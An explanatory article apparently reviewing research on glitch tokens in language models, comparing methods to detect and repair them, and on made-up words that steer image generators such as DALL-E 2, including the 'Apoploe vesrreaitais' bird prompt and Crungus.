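Wu and colleagues compared their search with Land and Bartolo's indicators and with GlitchHunter, the tool from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that looks for dense clusters of glitch tokens. The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found among the first 2,000 tokens it picked.

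| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's indicators | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mean of ten models | 93.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over the indicators is about 11%, though the gap is much larger in some models. GlitchHunter did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, where they reported that it found 63.2% of glitch tokens on average. The models and tests were different, and Wu and colleagues were evaluating a competitor, so that gap may not carry over to other settings.

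In all ten models, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones. This makes it more likely that near ties caused davinci-instruct-beta's varying answers at temperature 0. However, Wu and colleagues tested other models and measured averages, so they didn't observe such a tie.

High entropy means the model is uncertain, which could result from under-training or from anything else that makes a token hard to read. GlitchMiner also uses its earlier results to guide its search, while the indicators produce a fixed ranking, so the extra tokens it finds could still be moderately under-trained ones that rank lower on the list.

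### Glitch tokens that may not be under-trained

The number of glitch tokens found in Llama 2 depends heavily on the test. Wu and colleagues found 532 in the chat version of the 7B model, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Wu and colleagues count a token if the model gives a higher probability to another answer in all three prompts. Land and Bartolo require the token's probability to stay below 1% despite many examples. Hundreds of tokens seem to fall between these thresholds because the model has learned something about them, but not enough to repeat them reliably.

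The broader tests by Tang and colleagues flag more than a tenth of the tokens in every vocabulary, and it is hard to believe that so many are under-trained. But the tests classify tokens only by behaviour, without comparing them with training frequencies or embeddings, so the counts don't show how many actually are.

Land and Bartolo describe a clear exception in AI21's Jamba model. According to the indicators, the token that marks the start of a text was obviously present in training, yet the highest probability they could get Jamba to assign it was about 0.00000001. The failure occurs because Jamba constantly reads this token but never has to write it. They also mention models that always translate a foreign token into English instead of repeating it. A model has to know what a token means to translate it, so those failures have little to do with under-training.

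*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), which analyses the output tables of language models, still gives the standard explanation that glitch tokens come from mismatched training data. It also describes their vectors as geometrically isolated. The explanation fits the OLMo results, but "isolated" is a poor description of the glitch tokens in GPT-J, whose vectors are unusually close to all the other tokens' vectors.

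Researchers could look for well-trained glitch tokens directly by running the broader repetition and spelling tests on OLMo and comparing the failures with how often each token appears in its training data. The 16 tokens that failed the strict test despite having less suspicious vectors would be a good place to start.

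## Repair experiments as a test of the cause

In OLMo, poorly trained vectors and failures usually occur together, but this correlation doesn't rule out other causes. A repair is a more direct test. If a token fails because the model never learned a good vector for it, the same text should work when the model receives it as other, better-trained tokens.

Tang and colleagues built their repair tool, GlitchPatch, on this idea. In their example, a model given the glitch token "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When given "fort awesome", which reaches the model as ordinary tokens, it described an icon library, which was the relevant answer. The added space changes the text as well as the tokens, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the token caused the error. GlitchPatch instead replaces the token's number with the numbers of smaller tokens that spell the same string,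 and the model then gave a relevant answer for "fortawesome" too.

The wrong answer suggests that the vector for "fortawesome" wasn't empty. The model seems to have learned something about forts from it, but not what the whole name refers to.

### Can models read text in unusual pieces?

The test only works if a model can read a word split into pieces that its tokenizer would never produce. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 20 standard benchmarks with the prompts split either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

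| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting one word and leaving the rest of the prompt alone should do less harm than this, but even a small loss matters for the repair test. If a model also fails on the replacement pieces, it may have trouble processing those pieces, so the failure doesn't rule out a bad original vector.

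Base models did much worse. Given a prompt split into single characters, one began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think both kinds of model interpret such prompts correctly, but as misspelled text. A base model continues in the same style, while a model trained to answer instructions writes its reply as a separate text with normal spelling. Repair by retokenization is therefore a fairer test on chat models, which Tang and colleagues used.

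### Deleting the merge rules

The simplest way to stop a glitch token from forming is to delete the merge rule that creates it. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-27B. They ran the GlitchQuiz tasks (repetition, spelling and length) on every token. They then deleted the last merge rule for every glitch token at once, re-split every string in the vocabulary and repeated the tests.

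| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.82% | 9.73% | 17.17% | 18.91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.73% | 6.48% | 11.86% | 12.74% |

Both models failed on more tokens after the deletion than before, because they have many more normal tokens than glitch tokens. In Llama, the deletion fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

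The damage occurs because the tokenizer builds some normal tokens from glitch tokens. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the word fails the tests. In the toy vocabulary, deleting the rule for "gol" would likewise prevent the tokenizer from forming "gold".

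The broken words act as an accidental control. The vector for "Infrastructure" was sound, and the model failed only because the word was split into unfamiliar pieces. A bad split can therefore cause the same failures as a bad vector.

Tang and colleagues also deleted rules further back in the merge history, which splits tokens into smaller pieces. In Llama, the share of glitch tokens that this fixed fell to 33.14% at the second level and rose to 37.84% at the third. In Qwen, it rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%. The number of normal tokens that broke grew at each level in both models.

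Applying the same splits only to the glitch tokens avoids this damage, but it fixed only 38% to 44% of them at the first level in the three models tested. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed only 48% to 54%, even with no limit on the number of pieces. These simple methods should have worked much better if a bad vector were the whole problem and models could read any split equally well. Some of the larger pieces were glitch tokens themselves, which could explain some of the failures, but that explanation is less likely for single letters.

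### Finding a split for each token

GlitchPatch instead searches for a good split for each glitch token separately. It considers every way to build the string from tokens that passed all three tests. In the toy vocabulary, "gold" can be built in four ways ("gold", "gol" + "d", "go" + "l" + "d", or four single letters) and "fan" in three, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible replacements for "goldfan". The pieces don't have to come from the token's own merge history. If the vocabulary also had a token "old", "g" + "old" + "fan" would be another option.

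Testing every option would take too long, so the program first gives each one a rough score, where lower is better:

J = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02 Δ

Here f(v) is the share of three short tests that the piece v fails, f(u, v) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces u and v, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Up to eight of the lowest-scoring options then get a fuller evaluation.

An option must then pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. The program compares the survivors on twelve more prompts:

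U = N_fix / 12 − 2 N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, N_reg is the number of successful prompts that now fail, and m₊ is the number that succeeded with the original token. Suppose four of the twelve prompts succeeded with the original token. A split into two pieces that fixes six of the failed prompts and breaks none scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.4975. If it also breaks one prompt, it loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, which lowers the score to −0.0025. The program accepts a split only if its score is above 0.05.

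The best split must also pass four final checks with new prompts. If it fails one, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the second-best split. Accepted splits go into a table, and GlitchPatch uses them to replace the listed tokens in any prompt before the prompt reaches the model.

GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. The average glitch rate dropped from 14.88% to 2.27%. It broke no normal tokens, because by design it never replaces them.

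Although the search tried several options for each token, it doesn't seem to have picked many that passed only by luck. In Qwen3.8-27B, 89.2% of the glitch tokens received a replacement, and 87.50% passed the final tests, which used different wording from the prompts in the search. The choice of pieces made a large difference. The repair rate was 71.83% with only one option per token and 73.82% with pieces only from the token's own merge history.

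### The tokens that stayed broken

GlitchPatch failed to repair 3,681 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Of these, 1,473 couldn't be split into other tokens that spell the same text, mostly because they were already single bytes or very short units. The experiment can't test the cause for these tokens.

The other 2,208 had at least one possible split. For most of them, the best split improved too few answers to reach the required score. A smaller group received a replacement but failed the final tests. These tokens may have some other fault, or the model may process all their splits badly.

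Tokens with more possible splits were easier to repair. The repair rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three possible splits and 98.7% for those with more than 50. Longer strings can be split in more ways, so the program is more likely to find a split the model can read.

The repairs also apply only to the exact model and tokenizer for which the program found them. Tang and colleagues note that developers would need to rebuild the table after any further training or change of vocabulary. Building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, which are common in AI research.

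### What success shows about the vector

GlitchPatch changes the input, not the model's weights. If a token's failure disappears, the model must already have been able to produce the right answer. This suggests that the cause is on the input side for most of the repaired tokens. It doesn't show that their output vectors are good, because the model could write the string with smaller tokens.

But a successful repair doesn't always mean that the original vector was poorly trained. Splitting a word into letters makes the letters easier to count, whether or not the model knows the word. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to count how often the most common letter occurred in strings from its vocabulary. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when they fed it single characters. Grouping digits in threes from the right also raised its accuracy on arithmetic with ten-digit numbers from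 36.5% to 70.2%. That improvement doesn't show that the model had never seen the original groups of digits.

Tests that don't depend on letters are therefore better evidence. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra write passages containing glitch tokens, then measured how well each model predicted the 32 tokens after the glitch token. These 32 tokens were the same before and after the repair. The repair reduced the average prediction error (the negative log-probability of the correct tokens) by 3.8%, so the replacement pieces gave the models information that the single token hadn't.

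They also asked five models questions about things whose names contained a glitch token. The share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3% after the repair. A large language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50. The improvement supports the idea that many of the original vectors carried too little meaning. Questions about comparable names without glitch tokens would show how much of the remaining 30.7% was due to the token rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge.

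### Repairs inside the model

Other researchers have tried to repair glitch tokens by changing a model's internals. If a successful repair showed where the fault was, these methods would place it in different parts of the model.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In Llama-2-7b-chat, glitch tokens produced unusual activations in both parts, and the differences from normal tokens were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output.

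Zhang and colleagues' tool identifies MLP neurons that are active for over 99% of normal tokens and others that are never active for normal tokens. When a glitch token appears, the tool adds a fixed amount to the values of the first group and divides those of the second by a fixed factor. It makes these changes in layers 19 to 28 of Llama 2, because changes closer to the output made the repairs less effective. The tool repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models.

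A poor input vector could cause a small error that grows as it passes through the network, so large differences in later layers don't show that the fault began there. GlitchProber applies the same correction factors to every glitch token in a model, which adds no information about any particular one. If the model can then repeat a token, the token's vector must already have contained enough information to identify it, so the token can't have been completely unlearned.

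*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit together with GlitchQuiz. GlitchEdit changes the suspected vectors without further training. It mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps a mixture if the model behaves better. This is close to a direct test of the bad-vector explanation because the rest of the model can stay the same, except that editing a tied embedding also changes the output vector. But the neighbours' vectors describe other tokens, so a successful mixture suggests that the original vector contained useful information in a form the model couldn't use well.

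Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, added a small trainable module to the later MLP layers. The module turns on only when a known glitch token appears in the prompt. Instead of changing a large weight matrix W directly, it adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + AB

This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduces the number of values to train. In Llama 2, a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 has about 45 million values, but the two narrow matrices with a rank of 4 have 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416. GlitchCleaner adds a pair of these narrow matrices to two matrices in each of ten layers, or about 1.2 million values in total.

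Fan and colleagues trained the module on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers and reported an average repair rate of 86.88%. They tested it on the same tokens with the same prompts, so it may have memorised some answers. The module had about 250 trainable parameters for each of the 4,743 glitch tokens in Llama 2. Fan and colleagues argue that training can repair glitch tokens because they are "essentially untrained tokens". But training can also correct a token that the model has seen often and still handles badly.

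Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on their ten models, using the three GlitchQuiz tasks.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 24.63% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Later layers, through an added module | 70.73% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens the model receives | 85.10% | 0 |

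The ten models together have almost 1.6 million normal tokens, so even 713 is a very small fraction. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did worse here than in their developers' own tests, which used mostly other models and mainly the repetition task. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model in both sets of GlitchCleaner tests, Fan and colleagues reported a repair rate of 95.09%, while Tang and colleagues reported 68.07%. Tang and colleagues also had to adapt their competitors' methods, so the exact gaps may not be reliable.

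All four methods have some success, though they intervene at different points, from the input to the later layers. A change in one part of a network can compensate for a fault in another, so a successful repair alone doesn't show where the fault is. GlitchPatch comes closest to showing this because it removes the suspected token, while GlitchCleaner compensates for it.

### One name for several faults

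The tests also use different definitions of a glitch token. Researchers have found very different totals for the 7B version of Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens.

| Researchers | Condition for counting a token | Tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fails one request to repeat it | 6,425 |
| Fan and colleagues | Fails a similar request that supplies the start of the answer | 4,743 |
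| Land and Bartolo | Stays below 1% probability in three prompts, among 639 candidates | 20 |

Land and Bartolo tested the base model, while the others tested the chat version, but this is unlikely to explain why the highest count is more than 300 times the lowest. Supplying the words "Here is the repeated string:" may explain much of the gap between the top two rows. Fan and colleagues also excluded 229 tokens that they couldn't test properly.

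The gap is similarly large in the newer Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues found that 11,733 tokens failed the repetition task. Adding the spelling task raised the count to 16,579, and adding the length task raised it to 22,026, or 17.17% of the vocabulary. In the earlier Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo's 556 confirmed tokens made up about 0.4% of the vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, but this probably isn't the main reason GlitchQuiz found more, since testing all of OLMo's vocabulary added only 16 tokens to their count. Most of the additional tokens are therefore probably ones that a model can produce with enough help.

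Another detail from the GlitchPatch search supports this. Only about 0.1% of the flagged tokens in Qwen3.8-27B failed all twelve prompts that the program used to compare splits. A model could pass some of these prompts by guessing, such as the one that asks whether a token's length is within a given range. Even so, if most of the flagged tokens were completely unreadable, many more than one in a thousand should have failed all twelve.

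Fan and colleagues give two examples of how differently DeepSeek-V3 can fail. Asked to repeat "ennettuna", the model answered "abcabcabcabc". Asked to spell "ispiele", it answered "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". "Ispiele" is the end of the German word "Beispiele", which means "examples", so the model apparently associated the fragment with its meaning but not with its letters. Nothing in the first answer suggests that the model had learned anything about "ennettuna".

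The claim that all glitch tokens have one cause is therefore hard to defend. Severe under-training is a good explanation for the few hundred tokens that fail strict tests and have suspicious vectors. For the many thousands that GlitchQuiz adds, a weaker claim fits better, namely that the token's vector lacks some information the task requires. Smaller tokens often supply that information. A model may see a token millions of times without learning its letters, because predicting the next word rarely depends on them.

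The repair rate mostly reflects these milder cases. Even if Llama-3.1-8B has as many severely under-trained tokens as Llama 3 8B, they would make up only about 2.5% of the 22,026 that GlitchQuiz flagged. GlitchPatch left 3,304 tokens in that model unrepaired, so it could have failed on every severe case and still reached its 85.00%. Such a complete failure is unlikely, since well-trained pieces should help most when the original vector carries little information. A separate repair rate for the tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's test would show how well GlitchPatch handles the severe cases.

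## The gibberish found in DALL-E 2's pictures

Splitting a glitch token into smaller tokens often lets a language model process the string normally. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" already reaches DALL-E 2's text encoder in pieces, so the birds it produces need a different explanation. Daras and Dimakis copied the string from the lettering in a picture that DALL-E 2 had generated, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" and other glitch tokens came from the web, where people and their software had put them.

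### From lettering to prompt

In 2022, DALL-E 2 could produce convincing photographs but hardly spell. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* repeats an example from OpenAI's research, in which a sign meant to read "Deep Learning" came out as "Deinp Lerpt" or "Diep Deep". The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) explained on Twitter that the model draws letters and parts of letters and tries to fit them together, which works better for scenes than for words.

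Daras and Dimakis noticed that this garbled text was less random than it looked. They devised a way to study it using only prompts and the resulting pictures. To find a word for vegetables, they asked for a picture likely to contain writing on the subject, such as "The word vegetables written in 10 languages". They then entered the text from that picture as a new prompt and looked at what the new pictures showed.

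The prompt that led to the birds was "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". The resulting picture contained two gibberish strings, and repeating the prompt produced a third. A similar prompt about whales produced a fourth.

| String | Request that produced the lettering | Pictures from the string |
|---|---|---|
| "Vicootes" | Farmers talking about vegetables | Dishes with vegetables |
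| "Apoploe vesrreaitais" | Farmers talking about vegetables | Birds, sometimes flying insects |
| "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" | Farmers talking about vegetables | Bugs in about half, mostly other animals in the rest |
| "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea." | Whales talking about food | Seafood |

Daras and Dimakis also report that text from pictures of the word "airplane" frequently produced airplanes, but they don't print an example.

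The table is better evidence of a repeatable effect than of a translation, since a string can make DALL-E 2 draw birds every time without being the model's word for anything in the original request. The matches between the pictures and the requests are weak evidence because many other pictures would also have counted as matches. Nobody had asked for birds, so Daras and Dimakis had to suppose that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables. Pictures of rain, weeds or tractors would have fitted a conversation between farmers just as well. Seafood goes with both whales and food, but so would fish, the sea or a dinner table.

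### Combinations and styles

Daras and Dimakis tested whether the strings keep their meanings when combined, as words in a language do, by joining two of them with an English verb: "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs, but others did not. This is roughly what one would expect if each string kept its usual effect, since the bug string alone produced bugs only half the time.

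However, the test doesn't show that the bug string contributed anything. A picture of a bird eating will often include an insect or a worm, whatever comes after the word "eating". A fairer comparison would replace the bug string with other gibberish and count the bugs again. Swapping the two strings would be even more informative, because DALL-E 2 is unlikely to draw bugs eating birds by default. However, it might fail to draw them even from a plain English prompt. Bach noted that the model could associate several concepts but could not reliably represent a relation between them.

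Daras and Dimakis also put the bird string into requests for particular styles, such as a painting or a cartoon. Some of these pictures showed flying insects instead of birds, so Daras and Dimakis described the shared concept as "something that flies". This description covers all the pictures, but it is much easier to satisfy than "bird". Most people would call a dragonfly a mistake if they had asked for a painting of a bird.

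### How many strings failed?

The Decoder reported that numerous experiments had revealed a hidden vocabulary, but Daras and Dimakis called their study of it "very preliminary" and admitted that the method doesn't always work. Some of the lettering produced unrelated pictures when they used it as a prompt. They tried various ways of getting text and tested selected parts of it, but robust strings were hard to find.

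They don't report how many strings they tried. This matters because a search through enough random strings should turn up a few with consistent effects. If one random string in 50 has such an effect, the chance of finding at least one among n strings is

1 − (49/50)ⁿ

If one in 50 random strings has a consistent effect, the chance of finding at least one is 51% among 35 strings and 87% among 100. The one-in-50 rate is only a rough guide, but *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) found that one of 50 random consonant strings passed a strict consistency test on a different generator.

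The number of pictures per string is also missing. If "about half" means five pictures out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If it means 50 out of 100, the range is 40% to 60%.

Another weakness is that people had to read the distorted letters by eye, as *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out. Daras and Dimakis were unsure of the whales' exact words. Their paper has "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", while Daras's web page for the paper has "Wa ch zod rea." The web page also spells the second word of the bird string "vesrreaitars" in one place. That may be a mistake, but if both spellings produce birds, the ending of the word can't matter much.

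The observation that a typed string produces birds holds even if someone misread the letters in the original picture. But a misreading weakens the string's connection with that picture, because the transcriber helped to create the string.

### The reaction on Twitter

Daras announced the finding on 31 May 2022 in a tweet, reprinted by ScienceAlert, that began "DALLE-2 has a secret language." Few people could check this because DALL-E 2 was still in a closed test. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* also warned that the pictures people shared were hand-picked from many others.

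Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst with access to DALL-E 2, tried the whale prompt himself. According to IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, his first few pictures contained no readable text, so he continued until he got one that read "Evve waeles". Hilton thought that this was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and that Daras had been lucky to get a string that produced pictures of food.

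His result counts against the idea that the model has a vocabulary. A model with its own word for whale food should use it more than once, but the same request produced quite different lettering. Bach also wrote that the "secret words" changed every time. He considered their connection with the lettering spurious, though he did not think the birds were a hoax.

"Evve waeles" also suggests a more ordinary reason why text from a picture, used as a prompt, might produce the same subject again. If DALL-E 2 tries to write a word from the request and misspells it, the misspelling may still be close enough to the real word to work as a prompt. "Vicootes" could be a badly misspelled "vegetables", but this is a guess. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from various languages among their strings and found none.

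Hilton also added "3D render" to the bug string, which produced sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. An English word for bugs should keep producing bugs far more reliably when the style changes. His best guess was that the results were due to chance, but he granted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" did produce birds every time.

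Daras and Dimakis accepted some of this criticism. The tweet had claimed a language, but their paper's title refers to a "vocabulary", though Daras's web page still refers to "the DALLE-2 language". The paper's limitations section reports that the bug string worked about half the time. They thanked Ludwig Schmidt, Rachael Tatman and others on Twitter for constructive feedback, but maintained that even a few gibberish prompts with consistent effects are a serious problem for anyone trying to understand these models. The paper later appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

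An article in The Conversation also said that "vocabulary" might be more accurate than "secret language", but that outsiders could not be sure. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, thought that even "hidden vocabulary" might be misleading, because most of the gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures had no reliable association with any subject, and even the bird string might be less strongly linked to birds than the word "bird" is.

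### Swifts, weavers and shared tokens

The most specific explanation for why the made-up word "apoploe" produces birds is based on how the tokenizer splits it. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests that the tokens may be "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière pointed out that the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers), begin with "apo" and "plo".

Captions with these names would often accompany pictures of birds, so CLIP could have learned to associate the fragments with birds. Many everyday English words, such as "apology" and "plot", also begin with "apo" or "plo", but common words usually have their own tokens. The fragments are therefore used mostly in rarer words, including scientific names. A prompt with both fragments side by side might resemble a caption about birds, even though no bird has that name.

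Millière presented this only as a possibility and thought it might explain at least part of the effect. Its weakness is that people looked for the names after they had seen the birds. There are over 200 bird families and thousands of smaller groups, so a search for a similar name has many chances to succeed. Apoidea, the group that includes bees, also begins with "apo" and could be used to explain the flying insects, which shows how easy it is to find a match afterwards. Matching two fragments in a row is more impressive than matching one, but it still doesn't test the explanation.

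The explanation also leaves out "vesrreaitais" and the other three strings. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests that fragments of the bug string might have appeared with bugs half the time and with other animals the rest of the time, but it doesn't identify any such fragments. The half of the pictures that didn't show bugs mostly showed other animals, so the string may simply have resembled the scientific name of some creature.

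Millière also tried the idea in reverse by making up words from parts of real ones. For example, "uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. This is better evidence than the search for bird names, because he chose the subject before he saw the pictures. It shows that fragments of real words can determine what DALL-E 2 draws, but not that "apo" and "plo" produced the birds in the earlier example.

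The Conversation reports that removing single characters from the gibberish seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways. This also fits the tokenizer explanation, because removing one letter can change how a tokenizer splits the rest of a word. In the toy vocabulary, "goldfan" is one token, but without the "l" it becomes "go", "d" and "fan". If the effect depends on particular tokens, the pictures should change too. But the report is weak evidence without a list of which letters changed what, because the text encoder would receive a different prompt under any explanation.

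### Could the birds be an accident?

Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that CLIP represents the bird string by a vector close to that of "bird". This is compatible with the tokenizer explanation, since the shared tokens could move the vector there. The vector could also be near "bird" by chance.

Bach's thread describes how this would happen by chance. Even a random string has a position in the embedding space, and if that position happens to be near "bird", the string will produce birds each time. Hilton's observation that the birds appeared every time is therefore not evidence against chance, since a string can get its subject by chance and still produce it consistently. A search that kept only the consistent strings would make these chance matches look meaningful.

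Someone with access to DALL-E 2 could have used a few dozen prompts to test the explanations against each other. If the tokens "apo" and "plo" cause the birds, "Apoploe" should still produce them with a different second word, and replacing "Apoploe" while keeping "vesrreaitais" should remove them. If the position of the whole string is an accident, changing either word could remove the birds.

Researchers could also measure how similar the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is to the vector for "bird", then do the same for many random strings of about the same length. A high similarity would mean little if the random strings often scored as high. DALL-E 2's users could not see its vectors, and public versions of CLIP would provide only indirect evidence because they may represent the string differently. None of the participants in the 2022 debate mentioned here reported such a measurement,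 so the conjecture was still untested when the discussion ended.

Daras and Dimakis also asked whether Imagen, Google's image generator, had a hidden vocabulary. Imagen used a language model instead of CLIP as its text encoder, so the answer could have separated the explanations. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds there too, the cause would probably be something the two systems shared, such as associations between Latin names and birds in their training data. If it produced something else, the cause would more likely be CLIP or its tokenizer.

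### A later attempt with DALL-E 3

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of the method, on DALL-E 2 or on a newer generator. The closest thing is a short post by Weaviate, a database software company, written just after OpenAI released DALL-E 3. Its writer asked for the two farmers again, this time with English subtitles, and still got gibberish. The string "cagama gur gerano" then produced what the post describes as a fantasy creature.

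The writer concluded that the method still worked, but gave no count of strings or pictures and tried no random strings for comparison. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, so the creature didn't match the request. A fantasy creature is also a natural thing to draw for a name nobody has heard of. DALL-E 3 usually received its prompts through ChatGPT, which first rewrote them in more detail, so ChatGPT might have invented the creature while rewriting the prompt.

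Image generators have since become much better at spelling, so their pictures contain less gibberish to copy and the original method is harder to repeat.

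## Nonsense words built on purpose

Daras and Dimakis started with gibberish from DALL-E 2 and then tried to work out what it referred to. Other researchers start with a hypothesis about which parts of a word influence an image generator. They then make up words to fit the hypothesis, which linguists call nonce words, and check whether the pictures match.

### Words spliced from several languages

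Millière made "uccoisegeljaros", his word for birds, with a method he called macaronic prompting, after an old term for writing that mixes languages. Web captions come in many languages, so an image generator can learn to associate pieces of foreign words with pictures even if its developers did not intend it.

He made similar words for nine other subjects, including "insekafetti" for bugs, "coniglapkaninc" for rabbits and "exaspenttausacion" for exasperation. He printed unselected sample pictures from DALL-E 2 and found them highly consistent. But he didn't say how many other words he had tried, so his success rate is unknown.

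These words look like gibberish only to people who don't know the languages. Someone who reads Italian, French and German could probably work out "coniglapkaninc" from "coniglio", "lapin" and "Kaninchen".

The pieces don't have to match the tokenizer's divisions either. Millière cut the words for birds at arbitrary points to make "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", and DALL-E 2 drew birds just as well, so the effect apparently doesn't depend on giving the encoder exactly the same tokens as the real words.

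He also tried some of his words on DALL-E mini, a smaller generator by other developers. Despite its name, it has a different architecture, tokenizer and set of training images.

| Made-up word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "maripofarterling" | Butterflies | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| "farpapmaripterling" | Butterflies | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| "voiscellpajaraux" | Birds | Birds | Houses |
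| "eidelucertlagarzard" | Lizards | Lizards | Houses |

The two butterfly words share most of their source words. "Farpapmaripterling" combines parts of "farfalla", "papillon", "mariposa" and "Schmetterling", while "maripofarterling" leaves out "papillon" and begins with a longer piece of "mariposa". In DALL-E mini, the first produced mushrooms and the second produced butterflies. Knowing where the pieces came from is therefore not enough to predict what a particular generator will draw.

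Some of Millière's words worked only in DALL-E 2, while none seemed to work only in DALL-E mini. He suggested that this was because larger models learn stronger associations between word pieces and pictures. However, if he developed the words on DALL-E 2 and then tried them on DALL-E mini, the same pattern would appear whichever model was larger.

### Names that resemble a type

A made-up word can also produce pictures of a subject without containing part of any real word for it. Millière called this evocative prompting. Words in some fields share typical endings and letter combinations, and a new word with the same features may produce pictures from that field. Species names in fake Latin produced pictures of living things, and "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen" produced pictures associated with medicines. "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano"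 produced views of an old Italian town.

English readers would probably guess most of these. They have never heard of a place called Woldenbüchel, but they can infer a good deal from the name about where it would be. Such words have no established meaning, but both people and models can get information from their spelling.

The spelling of a made-up word usually gives only vague information. For "Beaussoncour", DALL-E 2 drew a historic French town, while DALL-E mini drew something like 17th-century French portraits. Both results were recognisably French, but the spelling didn't determine whether the subject was a place or a person.

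The Latin endings suggest a living thing, and adding pieces of English narrows down which kind. "Cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals, "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, and "scariosus ferocianensis" produced scorpions and other creepy-crawlies.

Millière thought the houses that DALL-E mini drew for "voiscellpajaraux" and "eidelucertlagarzard" might be a success of this second kind, with French-looking words leading to French-looking buildings. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because either birds or houses could then count as a success, the first for the pieces of the word and the second for its general look. A fair test would need to predict which result to expect before anyone generates the pictures.

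He also put spliced words into English sentences, with some success. One prompt asked for an "eidelucertlagarzard" eating a "maripofarterling". As with the earlier birds eating bugs, the model might draw a lizard eating an insect anyway. His prompt "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber" is a better test, because an ordinary picture wouldn't show a butterfly landing on a firefighter.

### Crungus

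The most famous nonsense word for an image generator is "Crungus". In June 2022 Guy Kelly, a voice actor and Twitch streamer, typed it into DALL-E mini and got similar pictures of a hairy monster. According to TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon*, Kelly had made the word up and asked his Twitter followers to explain the result.

One suggested source for Crungus was Krampus, a horned figure from Alpine folklore, but DALL-E mini drew different pictures when given that name. "Crungus" also resembles "fungus" and "grungy", and ends like the stage name of the heavy metal singer Oderus Urungus. These resemblances don't prove where the monster came from.

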